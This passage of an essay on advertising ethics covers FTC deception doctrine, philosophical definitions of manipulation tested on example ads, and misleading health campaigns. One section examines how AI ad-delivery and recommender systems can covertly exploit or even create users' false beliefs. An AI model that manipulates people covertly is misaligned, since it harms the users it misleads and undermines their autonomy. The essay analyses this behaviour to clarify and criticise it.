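The agency had already applied this reasoning to Winston, a much bigger brand, which R.J. Reynolds had advertised as having "no additives" since 1997. Swindle (1999), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, wrote that many consumers took the phrase to mean that Winstons were less harmful, and that this belief was "presumably important" to their purchases. He was willing to infer that the belief would outlast the campaign, so he supported requiring the company to run a corrective statement for a year.

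The standard works less well when the seller did not cause the mistake. Reason's *Raging Bull* (1999) treats the fuss over Winston as puzzling, because the government had long let food companies profit from the same belief that natural things are better for you. The FTC can answer that an advertisement for additive-free cigarettes conveys a health claim, wherever people got the belief that makes them read it that way. In effect, the FTC treats the smoker's conclusion as something the seller said. That is a good answer when most of the audience would draw the conclusion, but it does not settle how common or how sensible a mistake has to be before the seller is responsible for it. The policy statement quotes an earlier decision in which the FTC said that bakers outside Denmark may sell "Danish pastry" even though a few people may believe it all comes from Denmark.

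Silence is an even harder case. The policy statement treats an omission as deceptive when it turns what the seller did say into a half-truth. But in International Harvester, a 1984 case about tractors whose fuel caps could blow off, the FTC decided that a seller does not deceive buyers simply by failing to correct a misconception they already had. It relied instead on its separate power over unfair practices, which requires it to weigh the injury to consumers against the benefits. An American Spirit packet with every claim removed would be close to this kind of case, even if half the people who looked at it thought the cigarettes were safer than Marlboros.

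Targeting complicates the second part of the test. When a seller aims an advertisement at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Its examples include children and the terminally ill. An advertiser who deliberately showed "additive-free" only to smokers who blame additives for cancer might be responsible for how those smokers understand it. How the rule applies is much less clear when an ad delivery system finds the same smokers by predicting who will buy, and nobody at the company knows what they believe.

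## What makes an advertisement manipulative: the philosophers' definitions applied

The law of deception concerns what people come to believe. "Manipulative" is a broader accusation, and critics direct it even at advertisements that say nothing false and leave nobody with a false impression. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, which mostly agree about easy cases and disagree about hard ones. To see where they disagree, it helps to apply each definition to the same four advertisements:

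- Hair tonic. A company advertises that its tonic cures baldness, and knows that it doesn't.
- The knowing chicken producer. A company advertises its chicken as having "no added hormones", which is true of all American chicken. It has read the surveys, knows that many shoppers think other brands contain hormones, and counts on them to pay extra.
- The discounted coat. A shop truthfully advertises a good winter coat at 30 percent off. It shows the advertisement late at night to people whose browsing records suggest that they buy on impulse when they are tired.
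- The mistaken chicken producer. A new company runs the same "no added hormones" advertisement, but its owner sincerely believes that other brands use hormones and thinks he is telling shoppers something useful. The platform's delivery system learns who buys, and ends up showing the advertisement mostly to people who share his mistake. Nobody at the platform knows what these people believe.

The two chicken advertisements use the same words and work because shoppers make the same mistake. They differ in what the producer knows and in who or what finds those shoppers.

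Advertisers need data to aim the coat advertisement. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (Zard, 2024) describes how the American retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had disclosed that they were pregnant, then found other customers who shopped in the same way and sent them booklets about diapers. The same method could pick out people who buy impulsively, which, unlike pregnancy, is a flaw in judgement.

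### Influence that bypasses or fails to engage reason

Many writers say that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. On this strict definition, none of the four advertisements is manipulative, since even the man who buys the hair tonic reasons well from a false premise. The clearest example of bypassing reason would be subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine and an audience bought Coke because the words "Drink Coke" had flashed past too quickly to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hardly anything meets this standard. Guilt trips, exaggeration and peer pressure all give their targets something to think about.

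A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which is too broad. A gruesome picture of a smoker's lung may give smokers no new information, but it isn't obviously manipulative. Wearing a suit to a job interview isn't obviously manipulative either, although one suit is poor evidence of what someone is like to work with.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a definition in between. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2016), he says that an action manipulates people when it fails to "sufficiently engage" their ability to think a choice over before they make it. Susser and colleagues object to the word "sufficiently". Sunstein accepts that manipulation might be justified in an emergency, such as when the police trick a kidnapper into revealing where his victim is. But if the trick was justified, the police presumably engaged the kidnapper's reason as much as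 they owed him, so by Sunstein's definition they didn't manipulate him at all.

In a more recent definition, from the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein calls manipulation "a form of trickery" that shows people too little respect because it doesn't treat them as able to think and decide for themselves. In his book *Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025), he warns that a single definition may not cover every kind of manipulation. According to the Stanford entry, he thinks an approximate definition is enough for the law, which only has to identify the kinds worth regulating.

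"Trickery" doesn't describe all manipulation, as Sunstein's own example shows. He jokingly told his interviewer that he had worked on the book for fifteen years, and that if readers disliked it he would be so dispirited that he didn't know how he would cope, with two children and two dogs. He called this an act of manipulation, but it was a guilt trip, and anyone on the receiving end could see what he was doing.

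The hair tonic advertisement is plainly a trick, although Sunstein's book discusses lying under a separate heading. The knowing chicken producer is probably tricking people too. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, his summary of the book, Sunstein counts hiding crucial information as trickery, and this producer hides the crucial fact that every other brand could make the same claim. The mistaken producer isn't tricking anybody. The coat advertisement is harder to classify because it is difficult to say what the trick is, but it fails the 2016 test, since an advertisement aimed at tired people seems designed to avoid their powers of reflection.

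### Leading the target into error

Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford entry, proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards they can fall short of. A belief falls short if it is false, fear if the situation isn't frightening, and attention if someone dwells on a detail that matters less than others. He defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's state of mind fall short in one of these ways. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him a false belief about his wife and jealousy that her conduct doesn't warrant.

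Noggle measured the shortfall by the manipulator's own standards, so someone who sincerely passes on a mistake isn't manipulating. Others, including the philosopher Jason Hanna, measure it by what is actually false or inappropriate. The mistaken chicken producer, whose advertisement encourages a false conclusion that he himself accepts, is therefore manipulating by Hanna's standard but not by Noggle's.

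The knowing producer is trying to lead the shopper into error, though this isn't obvious, because he didn't cause her belief about other brands. But his advertisement uses that belief to give her a new one, that this chicken is better than the chicken beside it, and he knows the new belief is false.

Susser and colleagues argue that leading someone into error isn't enough for manipulation. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends keep putting the finest ones in front of you until you give in. They have made you want something you have no good reason to want. But you knew what they were doing and struggled with the decision, so Susser and colleagues say you were tempted rather than manipulated. Noggle would disagree, since open temptation was one of his examples of manipulation.

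Pressure is a bigger problem for Noggle's original definition. A parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging may have no false belief and no inappropriate emotion. To cover this case, Noggle widened the definition in 2025 to include inducing any kind of mistake. One such mistake is acting against one's own better judgement, which is how he thinks manipulative pressure works. The Stanford entry leaves open whether this is convincing. A parent who decides that ending the nagging is worth the price of a phone may not be making a mistake.

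The wider definition could also cover the coat advertisement if the woman who buys the coat had decided that morning to spend nothing until payday. She is right about the coat and the discount, but she acts against a decision she still agrees with. If she simply needed a coat, she has made no mistake.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influence that its target isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. They changed the martini story to show that manipulation can improve a decision. This time your friends know you worry about your weight and plan to spend the evening drinking, though you agree you shouldn't. They post articles online about the calories in alcohol, knowing you will probably see them. You read the articles and stay sober. Everything you read was true, and by your own standards you decided better than you would have otherwise.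 Susser and colleagues still call this manipulation, because your friends interfered in your decision without your knowing.

Sunstein had objected that "hidden" is too vague, because people never know everything that influences them. A government that prints frightening pictures on cigarette packets, for example, doesn't explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues reply that people rely on assumptions that usually hold, and that an influence is hidden when it violates one of them. Smokers correctly assume that the pictures are meant to discourage smoking. If they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the pictures so that people would drink instead, they would rightly feel manipulated.

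This reply helps with the chicken example. A shopper knows that an advertisement is trying to sell her something, so in one sense nothing is hidden. But she also assumes that a company mentions a feature because some of its rivals lack it, which is usually true. The knowing producer relies on this assumption in a case where it is false, so his influence is probably hidden in the relevant sense.

The coat is a clearer case, and resembles the articles about calories. Susser and colleagues say that manipulators usually exploit a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and that targeting makes this worse, but that manipulation strictly requires only that the influence be hidden. The shop targets her tendency to buy things when she is tired, and hides that it is doing so. If the advertisement carried a notice saying "We are showing you this because you tend to buy things when you are tired",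 and she read it and bought the coat anyway, the shop would not have manipulated her on this account.

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks this last result is wrong. *(Online) Manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) describes Zaire, an online marketer who knows exactly how targeted advertising works. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She had no plans to have children and tries to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk says that the advertisers are manipulating her even though she can see what they are doing and why.

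In cases like this, Susser and colleagues say that if you know about an influence and can't resist it, it is coercion, and if you could have resisted it but didn't, bad reasons persuaded you. Neither description fits Zaire well. Nobody has threatened her or taken away her other options, and a banner showing a pram gives her little reason to do anything.

Klenk also argues that the definition puts responsibility in the wrong place. Under it, a sneaky car salesman would have manipulated a customer only if the customer failed to see through him, and the natural remedy would be to train customers to be more alert. Susser and colleagues can partly avoid this objection because they separate manipulation, which has to succeed, from "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A salesman who gets caught has still engaged in a manipulative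 practice.

### Good reasons and careless sellers

In a 2018 definition quoted in the Stanford entry, Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". He adds that the target's rationality can remain intact, although most people assume that a manipulator has to damage or bypass it.

For example, suppose a mattress company tests forty slogans and keeps whichever sells the most mattresses. The winner happens to be a sound argument, that the company's mattress has a ten-year guarantee while its rivals' have two-year guarantees. People who buy because of it are responding rationally to a good reason. But the company chose the slogan only for its sales, and would have used a picture of a puppy if that had sold more. On Gorin's view, this looks like manipulation that works through good reasons. The same goes for the coat, since the shop picked its customer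 because she was impulsive, not because she needed a coat.

The Stanford entry raises a difficulty for every definition of this type, because there are several kinds of reason. The shopper who fears hormones has a good reason to pay extra for the advertised chicken given what she believes, but not given the facts. If the reasons that count are those based on her beliefs, the knowing producer's advertisement tracks them very well. It is manipulative under these definitions only if the reasons that count are those based on the facts. Pressure is also difficult for these definitions to handle. Nagging gives a parent a real reason to buy the phone, because buying it will make the nagging stop.

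Klenk's own definition moves attention from the target to the manipulator, who doesn't have to be hiding anything or aiming at a mistake. A person manipulates someone if he

1. aims to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
2. disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The second condition is about whether the persuader tries to reveal reasons. There are good reasons for a small girl to eat spinach, and a father who gets his daughter to eat it by pretending the fork is an aeroplane may care a great deal about her health, but he isn't trying to show her those reasons. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation and says it is often permissible. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), he compares the manipulator to the bullshitter in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who wants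 you to believe something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true.

Klenk's definition is easy to apply to the first three advertisements. The tonic company, the knowing chicken producer and the coat shop are manipulative because they chose what they did because it sells, and would have chosen it whether or not it showed buyers a reason. The mistaken producer is not manipulative, because he picked his phrase to tell people something he thought they would want to know.

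Klenk's definition also counts many other sellers as manipulators. The label "raised without antibiotics" tells shoppers about a real difference between chickens. But if the producer printed it only because it increased sales, and would have printed a picture of a hen if that had worked better, then by this definition he manipulated shoppers who learned something true and acted on it sensibly. Klenk grants that a great deal of commerce is manipulative on his view, and replies that manipulation isn't always bad. That is consistent, but it means that knowing an advertisement is manipulative is no longer enough to tell whether it is objectionable.

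### How manipulation relates to deception

Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation, the kind that works by giving people false beliefs. Shlomo Cohen agrees that there is manipulation without deception, but argues in *Manipulation and Deception* (2017) that intentionally causing a false belief isn't always deception. It depends on how the belief comes about. A deceiver gives you false information but leaves your judgement working normally, while a manipulator interferes with your judgement.

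Cohen describes cases of what he calls manipulation without deception. In one, a company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and customers come to believe, falsely, that the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. The company has told them nothing untrue, because pills have to be some colour and a colour is neither true nor false. In another, a shopkeeper advertises a discount for cash while his neighbour advertises an equal surcharge for credit cards. Customers wrongly conclude that his shop is cheaper, although the two signs contain the same information.

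He counts a true sentence as communicating a falsehood if competent listeners would normally take it to convey something false, so literal truth does not always excuse a seller. By this standard, President Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky is deception.

The knowing chicken producer is a difficult case for Cohen. He argues that if someone conveys only truths and a false belief results, the truths must have disturbed the listener's judgement, since they didn't supply any false information. But the shopper's judgement may be working normally on false information she already had. Nothing in the advertisement confuses or distracts her, and her conclusion would be reasonable if other chickens did contain hormones.

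Cohen's best reply is probably that "no added hormones" implies a contrast with other brands. If ordinary shoppers read it that way, the producer has communicated a falsehood and is deceiving them. If they don't, the producer is exploiting a mistake in a way that fits neither of Cohen's descriptions. Those descriptions also don't cover a seller who keeps quiet about a buyer's mistake.

Cohen drew the distinction partly for moral reasons, because he thinks deception always needs a justification and manipulation often doesn't. In a 2025 book, he went further and denied that any list of conditions defines manipulation. According to the Stanford entry, he thinks cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary.

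### The verdicts

The table uses Sunstein's recent definition and Noggle's original one.

| Definition | Hair tonic | Knowing chicken producer | Discounted coat | Mistaken chicken producer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strictly understood | No | No | No | No |
| Sunstein: disrespectful trickery | Yes | Yes, if hiding the facts about other brands is a trick | Doubtful | No |
| Noggle: trying to lead someone into error | Yes | Yes | Only if the shop hopes she will misjudge | No |
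| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Gorin: deliberately failing to track reasons | Yes | Yes, if reasons depend on the facts | Yes | No |
| Klenk: not caring about revealing reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not the producer, but perhaps the platform |
| Cohen: false information or disturbed judgement | Deception | Deception, if the phrase implies a contrast | Manipulation, if tiredness impairs her judgement | Neither |

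Whether the claim is true makes little difference in any row. Anyone who condemns the false tonic advertisement will usually also condemn the knowing producer's true one. Cohen comes closest to making truth decisive, but even he considers what a sentence conveys as well as what it literally says.

Whether the belief is true matters more. Suppose most other chicken did contain hormones. The knowing producer's advertisement would use the same words and the shopper would reason the same way, but she would be right. Sunstein would find no trick, Noggle would find no error, and Cohen would find no falsehood. Susser and colleagues would find nothing hidden, because the shopper's assumption about why companies mention things would hold. Gorin's verdict would depend on how the producer came to choose the phrase. Only Klenk's would clearly stay the same, provided the producer still cared only about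 sales.

But an advertisement can be manipulative even when the buyer's beliefs about the product are true. The woman who buys the coat is right about its quality and price, yet the shop has manipulated her under at least three of the definitions. This is persuasion through true information as far as the coat is concerned, because learning more about the coat would not change her mind, although learning why she saw the advertisement might. Whether that reason counts as a relevant fact is debatable, but Susser and colleagues would presumably say it does.

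The mistaken producer is the reverse case. His sales depend on a false belief just as much as the knowing producer's do, and you couldn't tell the two companies apart by surveying their customers. Yet by almost every definition, he isn't manipulating anyone. Counting mistaken buyers can therefore show that an advertisement works through false beliefs, but by most of these definitions, showing that someone is manipulating the buyers requires knowing what that person intended.

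### Can a delivery system manipulate if no one means it to?

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation must be intentional. People know that things such as the weather or the layout of a street affect them without their noticing, and they still feel that their decisions are their own. But they don't expect anyone to be meddling on purpose. They assume that they are not living like the man in the film *The Truman Show*, whose whole town is secretly a television studio.

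Engineers built the delivery system to increase sales, and it does so by influencing people. That distinguishes it from the weather, though it is not a person like the television producer. In the mistaken producer's case, everyone involved intends to sell chicken, but nobody intends to sell it through a mistake. The question is whether intending to sell is enough to make the advertisement manipulative.

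Some philosophers think that a person can manipulate someone without intending to manipulate. The Stanford entry cites Marcia Baron, who argues that a manipulator needs only to aim at getting someone to do what he wants and to be reckless about how he does it. Kate Manne goes further. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and this seems to be why she gives them, but she has never consciously had the thought. This argument applies better to the people who run ad-targeting software than to the software itself, which has no motives like those Joan could discover if she were honest with herself.

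The entry then considers a system that tries different versions of a web page and keeps whichever gets more people to buy, or to vote for a certain candidate. It may settle on features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could say that manipulation never requires intention, that it always does and so this isn't manipulation, or that the system manipulates only in a loose sense. One could also blame the designers for not taking enough care to prevent it.

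Klenk's definition of manipulation as carelessness seems to fit this last answer. A platform that shows people whatever sells, without regard to whether the ad gives them a reason to buy, is careless in his sense. Klenk also suggested in 2021 that machines may be unable to influence people in any other way, since most machines can't grasp what a reason is. That now looks too broad, because language models can explain reasons at length, but it still seems right about a system that only predicts who will click.

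Klenk's 2022 chapter offers a different solution by separating manipulating from being manipulated. If Iago turned out to be a robot without a mind, whatever was wrong with Othello's jealousy would still be wrong. Klenk concludes that people can be victims of manipulation even when there is no manipulator, and that they are victims because an injustice explains how they came to think or act as they did. If Othello had got the same idea from a bad dream, the result would still have been tragic, but he would not have been manipulated.

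The injustice has to explain the behaviour in the right way. A kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing but a piano, and she grows to love playing it. The injustice led to her love of the piano, but that love isn't a product of manipulation, because she could have developed it in similar circumstances without any injustice.

On Klenk's account, a delivery system can leave people manipulated without intending anything. Whether it did so in the chicken case depends on whether the shoppers suffered an injustice, which depends on what sellers and platforms owe to buyers who are already mistaken. Someone who thinks they owe such buyers nothing will say the shoppers were unlucky but not manipulated, and Klenk's account doesn't settle whether that is right.

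### Four features of manipulation by AI systems

Computer scientists have approached the same problem by asking what they could measure. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation might use (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and discusses how to detect each one, but doesn't offer a definition itself.

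A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the system receives in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a diagram of what affects what. If one arrow runs from the system's actions to a person's beliefs, and another from those beliefs to the reward, the system has an incentive to change the beliefs. The delivery system earns its reward when someone buys chicken, so it has an incentive to change what people buy. It also has an incentive to find people who are mistaken about other brands, because they buy more. It doesn't have to change anyone's beliefs about those brands, since it can choose people who are already mistaken.

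This would change if the system planned further ahead. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender system, which chooses what a user sees next, can't addict anyone in a single step but might do so over many. Similarly, a delivery system that chose a month of advertisements at once might gain by showing people alarming material about hormones in the first week and the advertisement for the chicken in the fourth. The system would then have an incentive to create the mistake as well as exploit it.

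Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective. Intent in this sense does not require a mind. They also cite a more detailed test by their co-author Henry Ashton, who drew on criminal law. Under this test, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result happens, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

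By this test, the delivery system intends to sell chicken. It could have shown the advertisement to other people, and it records sales, predicts them and is rewarded for them. But it doesn't intend to exploit a mistake, because it cannot observe whether a buyer is mistaken. It would have received the same reward for sales to well-informed customers who liked the taste.

Another test that Carroll and colleagues describe asks whether a system would change what it does if its actions had different effects. This test might give a less comfortable answer. Suppose schools in Ohio taught everyone the rule about hormones, sales there fell, and the software moved the advertisement to states where people still held the false belief. Where the advertisement ran would then depend on where people held that belief, although nothing inside the software represented it as a mistake.

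Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Ad delivery systems are highly covert, but covertness is hard to measure. Asking users whether an advertisement was exploiting them encourages them to say yes. Engineers may not fully understand the system, so there may be nobody who could explain it completely to users.

Even harm, which seems the easiest feature to measure here, is always relative to some alternative, as Carroll and colleagues point out. A shopper who pays 31 cents extra for a difference that doesn't exist seems to have lost 31 cents, but without this advertisement she might have seen one for a brand that was worse or more expensive. Choosing the comparison requires a moral judgement about what she was entitled to expect.

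The delivery system therefore has an incentive to influence people, does so covertly, and probably does them some harm. But it does not intend to exploit their mistake, so whether it is manipulative depends on whether the definition requires intent.

A more recent study of chatbots, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from them. This definition fits a chatbot that promotes a product while seeming to give friendly advice. It fits advertising less well, because everybody knows that an advertisement is trying to sell something. In the chicken case, shoppers don't know the means used to persuade them.

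### Objections to dropping intent

Leaving intent out of the definition lets us judge a system by what it does, but there are several reasons to hesitate. Carroll and colleagues worry about accidents. Many systems learn by occasionally trying something at random. Suppose a delivery system does this once and happens to show an advertisement that is covert, harmful and profitable. If the definition doesn't require intent, this single accident counts as manipulation, just as a settled policy would. Requiring intent separates systematic patterns from chance. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies the four features to European law, makes a similar point about the Act's reference to techniques used "purposefully".

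This objection may be weaker than it seems. A rule could require a pattern without requiring an intention. The test would be whether the system keeps doing the same thing after it has had time to learn. The mistaken producer's advertisement would satisfy that rule.

The objection on behalf of the honest seller is harder to answer. If only effects matter, a mistaken producer is as manipulative as a knowing one, even though he believed what he said. Most people would want to correct him rather than accuse him. Klenk's distinction helps because it allows the producer's customers to be victims without making him a manipulator, but it leaves open who should put things right.

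Calling the software itself a manipulator could also let people off too lightly, since a company might blame the algorithm. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers stay responsible for what their systems do, however unpredictable the systems become, even when we describe a system as having "intent".

Requiring intention also has a drawback, because intention is difficult to prove. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who notes that most American laws on deceptive trading don't require proof of intent, but that courts still treat intent as important evidence. When software produces thousands of versions of an advertisement, there may be no email or meeting in which anyone decided to exploit anything.

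It also gives platforms a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose an analyst at the platform surveys the people who bought the mistaken producer's chicken and finds that most of them think other brands contain hormones. If her managers read the result and change nothing, they can no longer say that nobody knew, and their position is close to the knowing producer's. The platform can avoid that position by never running the survey.

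## Health campaigns that mislead people towards a true conclusion

Smokers who thought additive-free cigarettes were safer drew a false conclusion from a true claim, and the mistake was bad for them. A health campaign can also mislead people but leave them better off. If misleading them is still wrong, harm can't fully explain what is wrong with persuasion through false beliefs.

### The drooping cigarette

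In 1998 the California Department of Health Services launched an anti-smoking campaign, which cost $21 million according to CBS News. T. M. Wilkinson's *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?* describes one of the department's television advertisements. A glamorous man at a black-tie party lights a cigarette as a beautiful woman walks towards him. The cigarette wilts, and she looks horrified and walks away. The same thing happens to other men, and a voiceover says that medical researchers now believe cigarettes are "a leading cause of… impotence".

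Scientists have warned for years that smoking can contribute to impotence. But even a leading cause of a condition may not make it likely. Suppose 2 in 100 young non-smokers are impotent and 3 in 100 young smokers are. Smoking would then cause a third of the cases among smokers, yet 97 in 100 smokers would have no problem. A young man who took an anti-smoking advertisement to mean that he would probably become impotent would be badly wrong about the risk, but right that he should stop smoking.

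Campaigners liked the subject partly because it was vivid. Clive Bates, who ran the British charity Action on Smoking and Health, said in the CBS report that people can easily imagine a shrivelled penis, while damage to the heart is much less obvious. California's health director had said of an earlier advertisement that "you need to push emotional buttons", according to the encyclopedia entry *California Department of Health Services, Tobacco Control Section*.

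Wilkinson grants that the impotence advertisement may be manipulative. His defence is that tobacco companies had spent years presenting smoking as manly and sexy. He contrasts it with a campaign for breast screening that plays on maternal guilt and presents the evidence selectively. As far as he knows, nobody has been manipulating women into avoiding screening, so that campaign would take away some of their independence, meaning their freedom from other people's control. The anti-smoking advertisement competes with existing manipulation, and might affect smokers in either of two ways:

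- De-manipulation. The smoker realises that there is another side to the story, or stops believing anyone, or simply becomes warier. Nobody is manipulating him any more, so he has gained independence.
- Substitution. The smoker throws away his cigarettes because he is now convinced that he will become impotent. He is as manipulated as before, but healthier. Since the two outcomes tie on independence, his health breaks the tie.

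Wilkinson attaches several conditions to the second defence. De-manipulation must be impossible, since it would be the better option. The gain in health must outweigh whatever people give up, including pleasure. The campaign's methods must be no worse than its opponents', and he thinks lying about health effects is worse than advertising cigarettes with a picture of a cowboy and no words. Finally, the campaign should not stop people from coming to their senses by themselves, though he doubts anyone knows how often they would.

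The tie also depends on the viewer. A man who smokes because his brothers do, and was never influenced by cigarette advertising, still has independence that a campaign could take away. A television campaign reaches him too, so Wilkinson's argument may justify what the campaign does to some viewers but not to others.

### Leaving out a true fact because it might mislead

In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2023), the philosopher Hugh Breakey examines a gentler way of steering people to the truth. He opens with a conversation about abortion, but an imaginary vaccine shows the problem more clearly.

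Suppose 950 of a town's 1,000 children have been vaccinated against a disease. In an outbreak, 38 of the vaccinated children and 20 of the 50 unvaccinated ones fall ill. The vaccine has cut the risk from 40 percent to 4 percent, but about two-thirds of the sick children were vaccinated, because nearly all the children were. A nurse is trying to persuade a father to have his daughter vaccinated. She leaves out the two-thirds figure because she is afraid he would conclude from it that the vaccine doesn't work.

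Breakey calls this rational manipulation. It has five conditions:

1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and rationally justified.
3. She knows a true fact that he might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this fact out because she worries that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

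California's advertisement left out how few young smokers are impotent, a fact that would have corrected a false impression, whereas the nurse leaves out a fact that might create one. She has persuaded the father through true information, because he would still agree to the vaccine if he knew all the figures and understood them.

Breakey thinks she has still wronged him, for three reasons. He did not consent to a conversation in which she would hide things he would consider relevant, and her method works only if he doesn't know about it. She also failed to respect him as someone who can reason, because she worked around the error she expected him to make when she could have explained it. And she took over part of a decision that was his to make.

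Misleading the father also has practical drawbacks. His new belief is fragile, because he may later see the two-thirds figure online and conclude that the nurse deceived him. He is also no better at reading such figures. And the persuader may be wrong, since people tend to overrate their own judgement. Breakey is especially worried about governments. He cites the journalist David Zweig's report that Twitter, at the request of American agencies, suppressed truthful concerns about Covid vaccines along with misinformation.

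One objection is that we tolerate jingles, perfume and attractive models, which don't appeal to reason either. Breakey replies that people expect those influences and can step back from them to think, whereas rational manipulation interferes with the thinking itself. Another objection is that the father is responsible for his own beliefs and could look up the figures. But he has no reason to look if the nurse seems to be giving him the whole story.

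The philosopher Stephen John raises a more serious challenge, arguing that most people have a false, idealised picture of how science works, so openness about ordinary scientific practice can make them doubt things that are true. In the "Climategate" controversy, for example, scientists' leaked emails damaged confidence in climate research. John concludes that it is sometimes acceptable for experts to hide how science works, because their duty is to serve the public's interest in having true beliefs. Breakey answers that this treats people's beliefs as a means to an end, and that good results don't normally excuse violating someone's autonomy. He allows a possible exception for rare and urgent cases with very high stakes.

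Breakey's verdict on the nurse seems right if she has the minute or so it takes to explain the figures. It is less convincing if she doesn't, and he himself says that leaving something out for lack of time is not rational manipulation. Salespeople usually aren't guilty of it either, because buyers expect them to give one side. Oddly, the same omission can therefore be worse in a nurse than in a tobacco company.

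### Four explanations of the wrong

If persuasion through false beliefs is wrong only because it harms people, the cigarette advertisement is wrong but the health campaign is not. Even the advertisement may do little harm to someone who switches from an equally dangerous brand, though it seriously harms smokers who would otherwise have quit. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hardly anyone thinks harm is the only thing wrong with manipulation, because then manipulating people for their own good would never be wrong.

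The entry's own example suggests otherwise. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend may well be justified, but honest persuasion would have been better. The same seems true of the California campaign.

Many philosophers say that Tonya loses autonomy, her ability to run her own life. If autonomy means freedom from other people's control, both the cigarette advertisement and the health campaign are wrong, unless Wilkinson's defence of the campaign succeeds. But the philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation doesn't destroy autonomy, because the target still makes the choice. She adds that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since courtship is full of it. Her critics can reply that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve their own goals. That is a good reply,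 but it implies that only the cigarette advertisement is wrong, because a smoker who wants to stay healthy is further from her goal after the advertisement and may be closer to it after the campaign.

In *Autonomy and Manipulation*, Timothy Aylsworth asks instead whether the target accepts, or would accept, how they were influenced. He borrows this test from the philosopher John Christman, who adds that the person must be able to reflect on the process with at least minimal rationality and without self-deception. In one of Aylsworth's examples, Samantha tells a social media site that she wants to stop smoking but can't find the motivation. The site works out that she unconsciously craves social status, and shows her advertisements that link smoking with low status. She buys nicotine patches and quits. Aylsworth thinks the site may not have wronged her if she would accept this method as well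 as the goal.

Someone who bought American Spirit because she thought it was safer would probably object if she learned how the advertisement had worked on her. A man who had been trying to quit for years might be delighted that the drooping cigarette had frightened him into quitting, while another might be furious. On this view, the same broadcast can wrong one viewer but not another. Aylsworth thinks most current advertising fails the test because people would not accept a company's profit as a good reason for changing what they want. The test is weak because persuaders will guess generously about what their targets would accept. Asking people first helps, but Samantha's site asked her only about her goal, not about its method.

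A third explanation is that manipulation is disrespectful. The Stanford entry quotes Claudia Mills, who says that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", using whichever ones work, good or bad. This seems to make both advertisements wrong, to the extent that the people behind them chose their messages for their effect and didn't care whether viewers understood the risk. Wilkinson takes this objection seriously, though he thinks the benefit to health might outweigh the disrespect. It is hard to explain disrespect without forbidding all appeals to emotion, and some of these appeals arguably help people to think. For example, an advertisement might make a smoker as frightened of lung cancer as he ought to be.

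These explanations all concern what happens to the person persuaded. Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, observes that most philosophers expect they can define the wrong of manipulation without mentioning any other wrong. An explanation based on trust does mention another wrong, which is breaking the rules that everyone relies on when they communicate.

Rebecca Brown (2025) argues in *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* that listeners assume speakers will tell them what is relevant, and that communication would break down if too many speakers abused this assumption. She objects most to health information that looks balanced but isn't. For example, a leaflet might say that a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25 percent and carries a 0.1 percent risk of liver injury. If 2 patients in 100 would have had a heart attack without the drug, it lowers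 the risk by only half a percentage point. The leaflet gives the benefit as a proportion of the original risk but the harm as a share of all patients, so the benefit looks 250 times as large as the harm when it is 5 times as large.

Brown is less troubled by campaigns that openly try to persuade, although she doesn't call them blameless. The drooping cigarette is mostly of this kind, since it is clearly not a medical leaflet, but the line about medical researchers appeals to the authority of science. "Additive-free" also abuses listeners' assumptions, since smokers reasonably suppose that a company mentions additives because they matter. On this explanation, both advertisements are at least partly morally wrong, and the health campaign could be the worse of the two, because people already distrust tobacco companies, whereas a health department that loses their trust may need it back in the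 next epidemic. Brown accepts that an emergency might justify such persuasion, particularly when other people are at risk, but she doubts that a threat to the listener's own health usually would.

### Does a seller have to correct a buyer's mistake?

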